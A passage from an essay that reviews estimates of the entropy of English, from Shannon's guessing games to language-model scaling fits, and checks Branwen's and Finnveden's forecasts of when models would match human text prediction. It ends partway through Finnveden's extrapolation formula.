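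In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King found a way to record confidence: they had people gamble. The subject divides some capital among the 27 symbols and gets back 27 times the share placed on the symbol that comes next. If $b_t$ is the share placed on the right symbol at step $t$, and the subject starts with one unit of money, the capital $S_n$ after $n$ steps satisfies

$$\log_2 27 - \frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2 b_t$$

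The right-hand side is a language model's loss, with bets in place of probabilities. Twelve people bet on 75 characters of the same Jefferson biography, and their losses ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. Two people who bet on 220 characters of a popular psychology book had losses of 1.26 and 1.30. These are human losses in the strict sense, but they come from two short passages, and someone who predicts well but bets poorly will have a higher loss.

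Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, report that Shannon's only subject was his wife. They repeated the guessing game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. (They also tried the gambling version, but most people gave up on it.) The upper limit on the entropy fell as context grew, reaching 1.41 bits at the seventieth character. The entropy is defined for unlimited context, so they extrapolated from curves fitted to these limits. Two curves levelled off at 1.39 and 1.35 bits. Another gave 1.57, which can't be right, since the measured limit was already lower.

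Because entropy concerns the best possible prediction, Ren and colleagues then kept only the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per letter, and estimated 1.22 bits. This probably selected easier sentences as well as better guessers. Their data also gave reason to doubt the older figures. When they drew random samples of 100 sessions, roughly the size of Shannon's experiment, most estimates fell between 1.12 and 1.47 bits, and the average was 0.07 bits too low because small samples miss rare surprises. Ren and colleagues also could not rule out an entropy of zero.

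### Context without a plateau

The idea that the entropy rate of text could be zero goes back to Wolfgang Hilberg's 1990 reading of Shannon's data. Under this hypothesis, each letter becomes more predictable the more of the text one has seen, without limit. A reader far into a novel, for example, knows the names, the plot and the author's habits. The novel would still contain new information throughout, but the total would grow more slowly than its length.

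Language models allow this to be tested on far longer passages than a person will tolerate. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how the loss of four open models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, depends on the amount of preceding text. On web pages, the loss was still falling at 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau, and the losses of three of the four models were almost identical beyond 1,000 characters. The loss on poetry was higher and seemed to level off. Scheibner and colleagues caution that such differences between genres may come from the models' training sets and not from the writing.

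*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so the steady fall over a finite range doesn't show what happens in the limit. Forecasts that use "the entropy of English" need to specify the kind of text and the length of context, because the value depends on both. Shannon's range is for a biography with 100 letters of context.

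A model's loss depends heavily on the kind of text. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 925 stories from Reddit and found a loss of 2.56 nats per token, or around 1 bit per character. That is far above the usual figures of about 1.7 to 2 nats for GPT-3 and Chinchilla, although the Llama model had much more training. The stories are harder to predict than an average page of training text. Zhong and colleagues also tried to explain the figure without using a model's predictions, by treating a story as a tree in which each part splits into at most four smaller parts. Random trees of this kind have an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token. The two figures are strikingly close, but the agreement is hard to interpret because the trees record where a text divides, not which words it uses.

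### The constant in the fitted curve

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for Chinchilla has five parameters that must be fitted together, including a constant of 1.69 nats per token. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to start from each of 4,500 combinations of values, adjust each one until the errors in the logarithm of the loss stop shrinking, and keep the best result. A change in one parameter can offset a change in another. For example, if the penalty for finite data shrinks slowly as tokens are added, that penalty accounts for more of the observed loss and the constant accounts for less.

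*Chinchilla Scaling* reports that the software used for the original fit stopped before it had found the best values. The published error bars were also implausibly narrow. Error bars that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. In the corrected fit, the data penalty shrinks faster and the constant is 1.82.

The correction changes Chinchilla's predicted loss by only 2%, but it reduces the estimate of how much the model had left to gain by more than a third. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the published formula gives a loss of 1.94 nats, which is 0.25 above the constant. The corrected formula gives 1.97 nats, which is only 0.16 above its own constant. The difference matters to forecasters who believe that models gain the important abilities as they eliminate the last part of the loss.

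The choice of formula matters even more. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two formulas to models trained on programs. Chinchilla's formula leaves a substantial constant term, while another, called Farseer, leaves almost none. The paper favours a limit near zero because a long enough stretch of context occurs only once and so has only one continuation. That is true of a finite collection, but whoever wrote the text might still have continued it differently.

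*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits Chinchilla's formula to smaller runs and finds that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between those runs and the predicted ones widens. This is a reason to doubt the constant, which is the formula's prediction for infinite compute.

Even a perfect model with a perfect formula wouldn't reveal the entropy in the strict sense, because training loss averages over all positions in a passage, including the first few, where the model has almost no context. According to *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), as learning succeeds, the loss approaches the average unpredictability over every context length from zero up to the longest used in training. A developer can therefore lower this limit by training with longer passages, without changing the text.

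More recent models have come close to the estimated floors. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from the losses of publicly released models to estimate an irreducible loss of 0.593 bits per byte, with 512 bytes of context. (In plain English text, a byte is one character.) The best model in the comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. The study uses each number in turn as the floor. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, at 0.682, is about twice as far from the floor when the lower number is used.

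### Why the numbers don't line up

The average number of characters per token depends on the tokenizer and the text. Scheibner and colleagues report that with OLMo 2's tokenizer, it is 3.93 for old poetry and 4.79 for web text. Using the wrong average changes the estimate of entropy per character by about 20%, more than the difference between the two versions of Chinchilla's constant.

| Estimate | What it is | Text | Bits per character |
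|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | Limits on the entropy, given 100 letters | Biography | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King | Losses of individual people | Biography and psychology book | 1.26 to 1.90 |
| Ren and colleagues | Extrapolated upper limit, best sessions | Newspaper | 1.22 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Loss of one model | Reddit stories | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Fitted constant | Chinchilla's training mixture | about 0.58 |
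| *Chinchilla Scaling* | Corrected constant | Chinchilla's training mixture | about 0.62 |
| *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* | Fitted constant | Test passages, 512 bytes of context | 0.59 |

The constants are close to Shannon's lower limit. This may be mostly luck, although people have taken it as a sign that everyone is measuring the same thing. The guessing games used only letters and spaces, while a language model also has to predict capitals, punctuation, digits and web-page clutter. The model also has thousands of characters of context, compared with 100 for Shannon's subject.

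Converting the units can't remove differences in the text either. Losses can be compared only when they are measured on the same text, with the same context. GPT-3's loss works out at about 0.58 bits per character on text like its own training data, the same as Chinchilla's original floor, while Chinchilla's actual loss on the web pages in the Pile was 0.667. Comparing these numbers directly would wrongly suggest that GPT-3 was the better predictor and had already reached the limit for Chinchilla's successors.

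### The last fractions of a bit

The entropy of human text is hard to estimate precisely. The most influential argument for using it as a target anyway is in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, where Branwen calls it the pretraining thesis. The argument traces what a model has to learn at each stage of training in order to improve.

Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per byte. Learning which characters are common brings the loss to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4, but the model still generates gibberish. Learning associations between words, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", brings the loss below 3, and at around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. By then the model has learned most of the frequent, easy patterns, and each further tenth of a bit takes longer. These figures are illustrative and based on Branwen's experience with small networks that predict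 one character at a time.

The patterns left to learn are rare and hard. Branwen gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats some ice cream because "she", or wrongly "he", likes sweet things. Anyone who understands the sentence would notice the error. But a model that always gets the pronoun right has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character lower than one that picks at random. A random choice between two pronouns adds one bit of loss, and the sentence has 73 characters, so the average difference is 0.014 bits per character. It is smaller across ordinary text, where such choices come up less often. Branwen estimates that other errors, such as a character who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

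On this view, a model predicts text less well than a person because of everything it still doesn't understand, such as cause and effect, other people's motives, and the point an essay is working towards. Branwen concludes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction", and that a model that predicted every text as well as a person could replace people in any job that consists of writing.

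The pronoun example shows that a tiny difference in loss can reflect an important ability, but not that it must. A model can also save a hundredth of a bit by learning the spelling of more surnames or the layout of more websites. This was one of Branwen's own doubts before GPT-3.

### The source of the human figure

Measuring the gap requires knowing the human loss. *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimates it at about 0.7 bits per character. A LessWrong reader followed the link and didn't find that number, only a list of estimates from 0.6 to more than 2 bits. The reader wrote that if those were estimates of human performance, it was quite plausible that GPT-3 had already overtaken people.

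Branwen answered that 0.7 was a personal judgement, and argued that experiments tend to underestimate people's ability because the subjects get little practice and the passages rarely demand much reasoning. Shannon's range went down to 0.6, and another estimate of the long-run entropy was 0.8. Branwen therefore thought it fair to round the published values down, and would not have been very surprised by even 0.6.

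The point about practice is reasonable, but the sources don't support 0.7 as an estimate of human loss. Both 0.6 and 0.8 are estimates of the entropy, which is the loss of a perfect predictor, and a person's loss can be higher. The lowest loss an individual achieved in Cover and King's experiments was 1.26 bits, nearly twice 0.7.

A footnote to the same essay uses a different human level. From a few benchmarks with patchy human scores, Branwen guessed that GPT-3 had about twice the error of a person, which puts people at 0.86 nats per token, or about 0.29 bits per character. That is less than half the 0.7 bits given in the main text. GPT-3, at 0.58 bits, had already passed the main text's human level but was still at about twice the footnote's. Branwen called extrapolating from the footnote's figure irresponsible, but people needed some such number to work out a date.

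Another estimate of human perplexity was 12, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro compared with GPT-3's 20.5 in a 2020 presentation. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced it to a 2017 study in which people rated how human various sentences looked, rather than predicting text themselves. The study fitted a curve relating these ratings to the perplexity of the models that wrote the sentences, then extrapolated it far beyond the best model to the rating of human writing. GPT-3's 20.5 was also measured on a different collection of text.

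### A direct comparison of people and models

The lack of a sound estimate of how well people predict text mattered because of an argument that Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made on LessWrong in 2020. He had worried that predicting internet text as well as a person might require human-level general intelligence. If so, the scaling curves suggested that GPT-4, GPT-5 or GPT-6 might reach it. But if GPT-3 already predicted text better than people, the hypothesis was close to refuted, since GPT-3 plainly lacked human-level intelligence. Later models in the series might then keep large blind spots however low their loss went. He said that learning GPT-3 was already better would lengthen his timelines a little.

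Branwen agreed that a model that matched people at prediction without matching them at reasoning or world knowledge would refute the pretraining thesis, but GPT-3, as far as Branwen could tell, was still well short of human performance at prediction. Another participant suspected that it was far ahead, because it tracks many small regularities that people ignore. There was already slight evidence for this, since Ren and colleagues noted that a 2019 network had reached 1.08 bits per character on Wikipedia text reduced to 27 symbols. That was below their own human estimate, though the network used longer contexts and was tested on different text.

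Shlegeris and colleagues paid 60 people $30 an hour to play an online game. Some players came from the researchers' own laboratory and others from a Facebook group. Each went through a random passage of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and guessed the most likely next token at every position. The site then showed the correct token. Players were right in 29% of their 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same collection, and even GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

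Tokens are awkward for people to predict because people have no reason to know where a tokenizer splits a rare word. When the researchers counted only tokens that form whole words, 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably. It is unclear how much of this came from removing the awkward splits and how much from removing rare names, which models predict better than people do. In an earlier experiment that Shlegeris and colleagues cite, which used a podcast transcript, 50 people combined scored 28% and GPT-2 scored 36%.

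A single best guess isn't the loss, so a second game estimated that. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for each position, but comparisons are enough. The probability $h(y)$ that a person gives to the true token $y$ is

$$h(y) = \left(\sum_{x} \frac{h(x)}{h(y)}\right)^{-1}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The 54 players saw a passage and two candidate tokens, the real one and one from a small version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and stated how much more likely one was than the other. The researchers weighted these answers to stand for the whole vocabulary. People again did worse than the small GPT-2.

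This second result is rougher than the first. It rests on 120 positions in the text. Players could choose only among eleven probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and poor calibration counts as poor prediction. But the method also tends to make any predictor's loss look too low, by up to half a bit in the researchers' checks. They conclude that human perplexity is high but can't say precisely how high. Because both games point the same way, it is hard to believe that people were better than GPT-3 at predicting web text in 2020.

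### Beating people without matching them

By Kokotajlo's test, then, predicting text as well as a person doesn't require a person's intelligence. Shlegeris and colleagues explain this result by noting that a writer needs to find only one good continuation, whereas a predictor has to give the right probability to every continuation that somebody might have written, including differences of style, formatting and subject that no reader would notice. Predicting web text also benefits from knowing more facts than any person can remember. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly argues that a model can beat people at prediction because it has stored more knowledge, and still plan badly.

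The loss permits this because it is an average. Sort the positions in a text into kinds, according to what one needs in order to predict them. If a share $f_k$ of positions is of kind $k$, and a predictor's surprise there is on average $g_k$ above the unavoidable minimum, then

$$L - H = \sum_k f_k\, g_k$$

where $L$ is the loss, $H$ is the entropy and no $g_k$ is negative. Suppose one position in a hundred depends on following an argument. A person has an excess of 0.5 bits at those positions and 1 bit everywhere else. A model has an excess of 5 bits at those positions and 0.5 elsewhere. The person's total is 0.995 bits and the model's is 0.545. The model wins easily, although its excess is ten times the person's wherever the argument matters.

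Because no term can be negative, a total close to zero forces every term close to zero, so near-perfect prediction rules out such a trade. If the model's total excess were 0.01 bits, its excess at the positions that depend on an argument could average at most 1 bit. The pretraining thesis therefore still holds for an ideal predictor, but the version with a human threshold fails. The experiment means the threshold can't be used to tell when to expect abilities, though it gives no reason to think that models would stop gaining them once past human level at prediction.

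The more rarely an ability is needed, the closer a model's loss must come to the entropy of text to guarantee that the model has it. If an ability matters at only one token in ten thousand, a model whose average loss is 0.001 bits per token above the entropy could still be 10 bits above it at each of those tokens. Confirming that a model had come that close would require knowing the entropy to within a thousandth of a bit per token, but the two fits of Chinchilla's constant, made from essentially the same training runs, differ by almost 0.2 bits.

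## Dating human-level text prediction from the loss curve

In a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen took human loss to be 0.86 nats per token and calculated two dates when a model might match it, 2027 and 2038. Branwen posted the same calculations on LessWrong as a "forecasting exercise" and had little confidence in them. They are still worth checking because Branwen listed every input, so readers can see which ones the dates depend on.

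### The calculation

1. GPT-3 has a loss of 1.73 nats and about twice the error of a person, so a person's loss is about 0.86 nats.
2. The curve fitted to the GPT-3 models gives the compute needed for that loss. Solving $2.57 \times C^{-0.048} = 0.86$ gives $C = (2.57/0.86)^{1/0.048}$, or about 8 × 10^9 PF-days. That is 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or 7 × 10^29 operations.
3. The compute behind the largest AI projects had been doubling every 3.4 months. Branwen counted 22 doublings, which take 6.3 years and end in 2027.
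4. GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, so a run 2.2 million times larger would have cost roughly $10 trillion in 2020. If the cost of a given level of performance halves every 16 months, 14 halvings bring it down to about $1 billion in 2038.

The arithmetic is correct apart from some rounding. A factor of 2.2 million is 21 doublings, not 22, and 21 doublings from GPT-3's announcement in May 2020 end around May 2026. Halving the loss exactly takes 1.9 million times the compute, so rounding the target loss down to 0.86 raised the compute estimate by almost a fifth.

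The two dates differ by eleven years because they are based on different assumptions about spending. The 2027 date is based on the assumption that somebody will pay whatever the compute trend requires. A run of that size in 2027 would still cost nearly $400 billion, by the cost figures in step 4. Branwen called the date "a little unlikely" and said that predictions like this are a good reason to expect the trend to break down. The 2038 date is when prices would have fallen enough for the run to fit a budget of $1 billion. With a budget of $10 billion, the date would be about 2033.

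Branwen took the 16-month figure from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who measured progress only in algorithms for classifying images. Branwen described the figure as covering progress in hardware too. Accounting for cheaper chips would therefore bring the 2038 date forward, if algorithms for language models had improved at the same rate as those for image classification.

### Where the factor of two came from

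To compare GPT-3 with people, Branwen needed text on which both had been scored, but found very little. Neither web text nor the Penn Treebank had a human score. The comparison relied mostly on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which requires the whole passage as context.

GPT-2's perplexity on LAMBADA was 8.6. GPT-3's was 3.0 with no solved examples in its prompt and 1.92 with some. The results table in OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement lists human perplexity as "~1–2", with no source. Branwen suspected that this was a guess based on how the test's passages were chosen, as did Shlegeris and colleagues. The test's makers had kept only passages whose last word human readers could supply. This also makes LAMBADA a poor guide to prediction on ordinary text, because it leaves out the words people fail to predict.

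The guessed range for human perplexity, 1 to 2, is too wide to support any particular ratio between GPT-3's loss and a person's. Those perplexities correspond to losses of 0 and 0.69 nats, while GPT-3's loss was 1.10 without examples and 0.65 with them. With examples, GPT-3 was already slightly better than the weak end of the human range, and no ratio to the strong end can be calculated because the loss there is zero. The accuracy scores are better evidence that people were still ahead on this test. GPT-3 got 86.4% of the words right with examples, while people got more than 95%, according to OpenAI's table.

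The other collection with a figure for human perplexity was the One Billion Word benchmark. GPT-2's perplexity on it was about 43, and the human figure was 12, which Omohundro also used. GPT-3 has no score on this benchmark because too much of it was in the model's training data.

Shlegeris and colleagues consider it a small problem that Omohundro's comparison uses two different text collections, since GPT-2 did only slightly worse on one than on the other. They call it a fatal problem that the human figure of 12 was extrapolated from people's ratings of sentences. The 2017 study that produced the figure also projected that models would need another 10 to 20 years of research to reach human performance, which means 2027 to 2037. That is almost exactly Branwen's range, but the agreement is weak evidence because neither forecast had a direct measurement of how well people predict text.

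### A perplexity treated as a loss

Another problem with step 1 is that Branwen applied the factor of two to a loss, although the scores that suggested it are perplexities. The footnote labels 1.73 as GPT-3's "WebText perplexity", but 1.73 is the loss in nats, and the perplexity is 5.6. Half of 1.73, 0.86, can't be a perplexity because perplexity is never lower than 1.

Halving perplexity always subtracts ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the loss. If people had half of GPT-3's perplexity, their loss would be 1.73 − 0.69 = 1.04 nats. A model would need about 42,000 times GPT-3's compute to reach that loss, roughly a fiftieth of Branwen's figure. This would move the dates from 2027 and 2038 to 2024 and 2030.

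Separately, the essay's main text mixes up bits and nats, which led Branwen to conclude that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss. This error doesn't affect the figure of 2.2 million, which is calculated from GPT-3's loss alone, but it makes the target look closer than it was. If one generation of models had halved the loss, another such generation would reach 0.86. The loss fell by only a quarter, so reaching 0.86 would take about two and a half more steps of that size.

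### How the target changes the answer

For any target loss $L^*$, the fitted curve gives

$$\frac{C}{C_{\text{GPT-3}}} = \left(\frac{1.73}{L^*}\right)^{20.8}$$

The table applies this to four targets. It calculates a date for each, starting from May 2020, first with Branwen's doubling time and then with the growth rate that Epoch AI, a research institute, measured for frontier language models after 2020. That rate was about fivefold a year (90% interval 4 to 6), or one doubling about every five months.

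| Target, in nats | Times GPT-3's compute | Operations | Doubling every 3.4 months | Growing 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20 | 6 × 10^24 | 2021 | 2022 |
| 1.2 | 2,100 | 7 × 10^26 | 2023 | 2025 |
| 1.0 | 95,000 | 3 × 10^28 | 2025 | 2027 |
| 0.86 | 2.2 million | 7 × 10^29 | 2026 | 2029 |

The compute column varies by a factor of 100,000, but the dates in each growth column span only five to seven years. The span is narrow because exponential growth in compute, if it continues, makes the dates less sensitive to errors in the target. A large enough error would still delay them considerably. Branwen thought the twofold gap between GPT-3 and people was probably a lower bound, and if the gap were threefold, closing it would take nearly 9 billion times GPT-3's compute, according to the curve.

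The essay's other estimate of human-level loss, 0.7 bits per character, is about 2.1 nats per token. That is a higher loss than GPT-3's, and on the same curve a model could reach it with about a fiftieth of GPT-3's compute. The compute needed to reach the essay's two human levels therefore differs by a factor of about a hundred million. The experiments by Shlegeris and colleagues suggest that human-level loss is at the higher of the two estimates, or higher still. If that is right, models had already reached human-level text prediction before Branwen tried to estimate when they would.

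All these figures also assume that the loss can fall towards zero, because the GPT-3 curve has no irreducible loss. If the true curve has an irreducible loss of 0.5 nats but matches the fitted curve's height and slope at GPT-3, reaching 0.86 nats takes about 85 million times GPT-3's compute instead of 2.2 million. With an irreducible loss of 0.8 nats, it takes about 24 trillion times. If the irreducible loss is above 0.86 nats, no amount of compute is enough.

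The 2020 data could not rule out that the target of 0.86 nats was below the entropy of GPT-3's text. The entropy constants later fitted for Chinchilla, 1.69 and 1.82 nats, are about twice that target. They describe different text, so they don't prove that 0.86 was unreachable on GPT-3's data. But if the entropy of GPT-3's text was anywhere near those constants, no human could have scored 0.86.

### Finnveden's objections

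Lukas Finnveden, who had separately extrapolated GPT-3's benchmark scores, found Branwen's version "pretty weird", according to Kokotajlo, who quoted Finnveden's reasons in a later post. Finnveden objected that Branwen gave no source for human performance. He also objected that Branwen started from GPT-3's performance on LAMBADA but assumed it would improve only as fast as general next-word prediction, when the loss on LAMBADA was falling much faster.

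GPT-2's published perplexity on LAMBADA was 8.6, a loss of 2.15 nats, and GPT-3's was 3.0, a loss of 1.10. The LAMBADA loss therefore roughly halved between the two models, while the loss on general web text fell by a quarter. A forecast should take its human level and its trend from the same kind of text, but Branwen took one from LAMBADA and the other from web text.

Finnveden's remaining objection was that Branwen ignored the expected change in the scaling law after the crossing point. In the main text, Branwen extends the curve by a factor of up to a thousand "before crossing over and hitting harder diminishing returns", but the footnote extends it by a factor of 2.2 million without accounting for that change. A forecaster in 2020 who accepted the crossing near its published position, at about 10^4 PF-days, and followed the slower data law from there would have estimated that reaching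 0.86 nats required about 500 billion times GPT-3's compute. The objection was a natural reading of the curves published at the time, but it now looks weaker than the others because Chinchilla later showed that the crossing came from training large models on too little text.

Finnveden preferred a different summary. On the benchmarks closest to next-word prediction, about 10^27 operations might reduce a model's errors to the level of workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, if benchmark progress continued at its past rate. If progress slowed to the rate of general word prediction, matching the workers on LAMBADA would take about 10^30 operations, close to Branwen's 7 × 10^29.

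### The compute of 2026

Developers have now reached the lower of Finnveden's figures but are far short of Branwen's. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. According to *New York Times* figures relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10^27. That is about 3,000 times GPT-3's compute and about a 700th of what Branwen's target requires. If training compute grows fivefold a year, closing the gap would take another four years. The 2020 curve gives a loss of about 1.2 nats for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, if all the compute goes into predicting text.

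But the old curve is no longer a good guide to the performance that much compute can achieve. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs had cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 44, halving every 13 months. This is a little faster than the 16 months that Branwen borrowed from image classifiers, so that assumption has held up fairly well.

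Dividing Branwen's requirement by 44 leaves about 1.6 × 10^28 operations, still about 16 times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. This adjustment is speculative because the largest runs in the experiment used 10^19 operations, about a 30,000th of GPT-3's compute, and because Patel and Han compared benchmark scores rather than losses, which aren't comparable between models trained on different data.

We can't simply look up whether a current model has reached 0.86 nats. The loss record that OpenAI's chief scientist published in November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), measures loss on the company's own code, whereas the 2020 target is based on web pages. The record still casts doubt on extending one fixed curve. Under a fixed power law, steady growth in compute brings a smaller reduction in loss each year, but according to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration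 in pretraining loss*, OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Models that can do research-level mathematics and long programming tasks therefore arrived with far less compute than the 2020 calculation gave for human-level prediction. This is consistent with the pretraining thesis, which treats human-level prediction as sufficient for such abilities, so models may gain many of them without reaching it. A forecaster who treated 0.86 nats as a requirement, and 2038 as the earliest year anyone could afford to reach it, would have expected these abilities more than a decade too late.

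The calculation also left out post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a useful system. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the January 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

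Such gains can be large even when the base model's loss stays the same. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov estimates that among models whose parameters anyone can download, scores at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the best scores. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models. If it does, forecasters with the correct human loss and the correct loss curve could still have dated only part of the progress they wanted to predict.

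## Estimating benchmark scores from loss

Forecasters can estimate benchmark scores by giving several models the same test, plotting each model's score against its loss, and extending the curve. This measures the relation between loss and ability directly, so forecasters don't need to know how well people predict text. Two sets of results from 2020 made this possible, one from a Google chatbot and one from GPT-3.

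### Perplexity and conversation

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. The paper came out in January 2020, the same month as Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws. It reported that the better a version of Meena predicted the next token, the better people rated its replies.

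Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific, because it would fit many other remarks. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the mean of the percentages of replies judged sensible and specific. The second question was necessary because a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time, more often than DialoGPT, a neural chatbot, at 62%. The trivial program's SSA was 35%, while DialoGPT's was 51%.

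*Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) compares eight versions of a conversational model, which differed in size, architecture and length of training but learned from the same data. Each version replied to 1,477 fixed openings and held about a hundred free conversations. A linear fit on perplexity explained 93% of the variation between versions in Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) in free conversation (R² = 0.93) and 94% with the fixed openings.

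The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and an SSA of 72%, while people talking to each other scored 86%. Adiwardana and colleagues thought lower perplexity might be enough to close the gap, but said it was unclear whether the trend would continue.

Eight versions of one chatbot are weak evidence for extending the line beyond the best of them. The line also leaves out gains that don't come from lower perplexity. In the same paper, the team raised the SSA from 72% to 79%, half the distance to the human score, by filtering the replies and tuning how the system chose among them. Nobody can place Meena on GPT-3's loss curve either, because its perplexity was measured on chat messages with a vocabulary of only 8,000 entries.

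### GPT-3's scores at eight sizes

GPT-3 provided a much broader set of scores. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each and gave them the same tests. Their average score over 42 benchmarks rose smoothly with size, and rose faster when the prompt contained solved examples. Brown and colleagues warned against treating this average as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself.

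The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the tests when the prompt included solved examples. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short description. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions.

| Parameters | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 33.5 | 22.0 | 7.0 |
| 350 million | 43.1 | 40.4 | 16.3 |
| 760 million | 51.3 | 63.2 | 26.5 |
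| 1.3 billion | 54.9 | 57.0 | 32.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 62.9 | 78.1 | 42.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 67.3 | 79.1 | 51.6 |
| 13 billion | 71.3 | 81.3 | 57.5 |
| 175 billion | 79.3 | 86.4 | 71.2 |

Apart from one dip in the LAMBADA column, a reader could have made a decent guess at the last row from the first seven alone.

On arithmetic, by contrast, the 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and other kinds of problem less than 10% of the time, while the largest model solved all the two-digit additions, 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions turned up in a search of the training data, and the model often made mistakes by failing to carry a one.

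On the word-scrambling tasks, performance mostly grew smoothly with model size. The curve steepened on one task, removing stray punctuation from between the letters of a word, where the largest model succeeded 67% of the time. No model could read a word spelled backwards.

### Finnveden's extrapolation

Finnveden turned these scores into a forecast in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), an essay on LessWrong. The first task was to put the tests on a common scale. Someone who guesses at random gets 25% on a test with four options and nothing on a translation test, so Finnveden rescaled every score:

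$$s = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{maximum} - \text{chance}}$$

Finnveden assumed that the maximum score on a benchmark was about 5% above the human score where one existed, and guessed the maximum for the rest. Finnveden then averaged the benchmarks within each of 11 categories, and averaged the categories. A plain average over benchmarks accelerated sharply at the end, mostly because of arithmetic, which had ten benchmarks while the typical category had four or five. Weighting the categories equally removed much of that acceleration. It also gave SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight tests, no more weight than a single unusual test of word analogies.

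Finnveden then plotted the scores against loss instead of model size. All eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than the January 2020 scaling plan recommended for the small ones. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so a plot against size would have understated how much scores rise with size when each model is trained efficiently. The horizontal axis was the logarithm of the loss, because it is linearly related to the logarithms of compute, data and parameters.

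On this chart, most categories improved at similar rates along roughly straight lines. Arithmetic and scrambling were exceptions, staying flat and then rising sharply. Another was ANLI, which asks whether a statement is consistent with a passage. People had written its questions to fool language models, and only the full-sized GPT-3 had begun to make progress on it.

To extend the trends, Finnveden fitted straight lines to every category except those three, and S-curves to every category except ANLI. An S-curve between 0 and 1 on a logarithmic loss axis has the form

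$$s(L) = \frac{1}{1 + (L/L_{50})^{k}}$$

where $L_{50}$ is the loss at which a model is halfway to the maximum and $k$ sets the steepness. Finnveden preferred the S-curves as a middle guess. The lines probably reached scores above 90% too soon, and the S-curves, if anything, bent too early.

The remaining step was from loss to compute. Finnveden didn't rely on the compute law, because it contradicts the data law soon after GPT-3, and instead used the formula that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted to size and data together:

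$$L(N, D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076/0.103} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{0.103}$$

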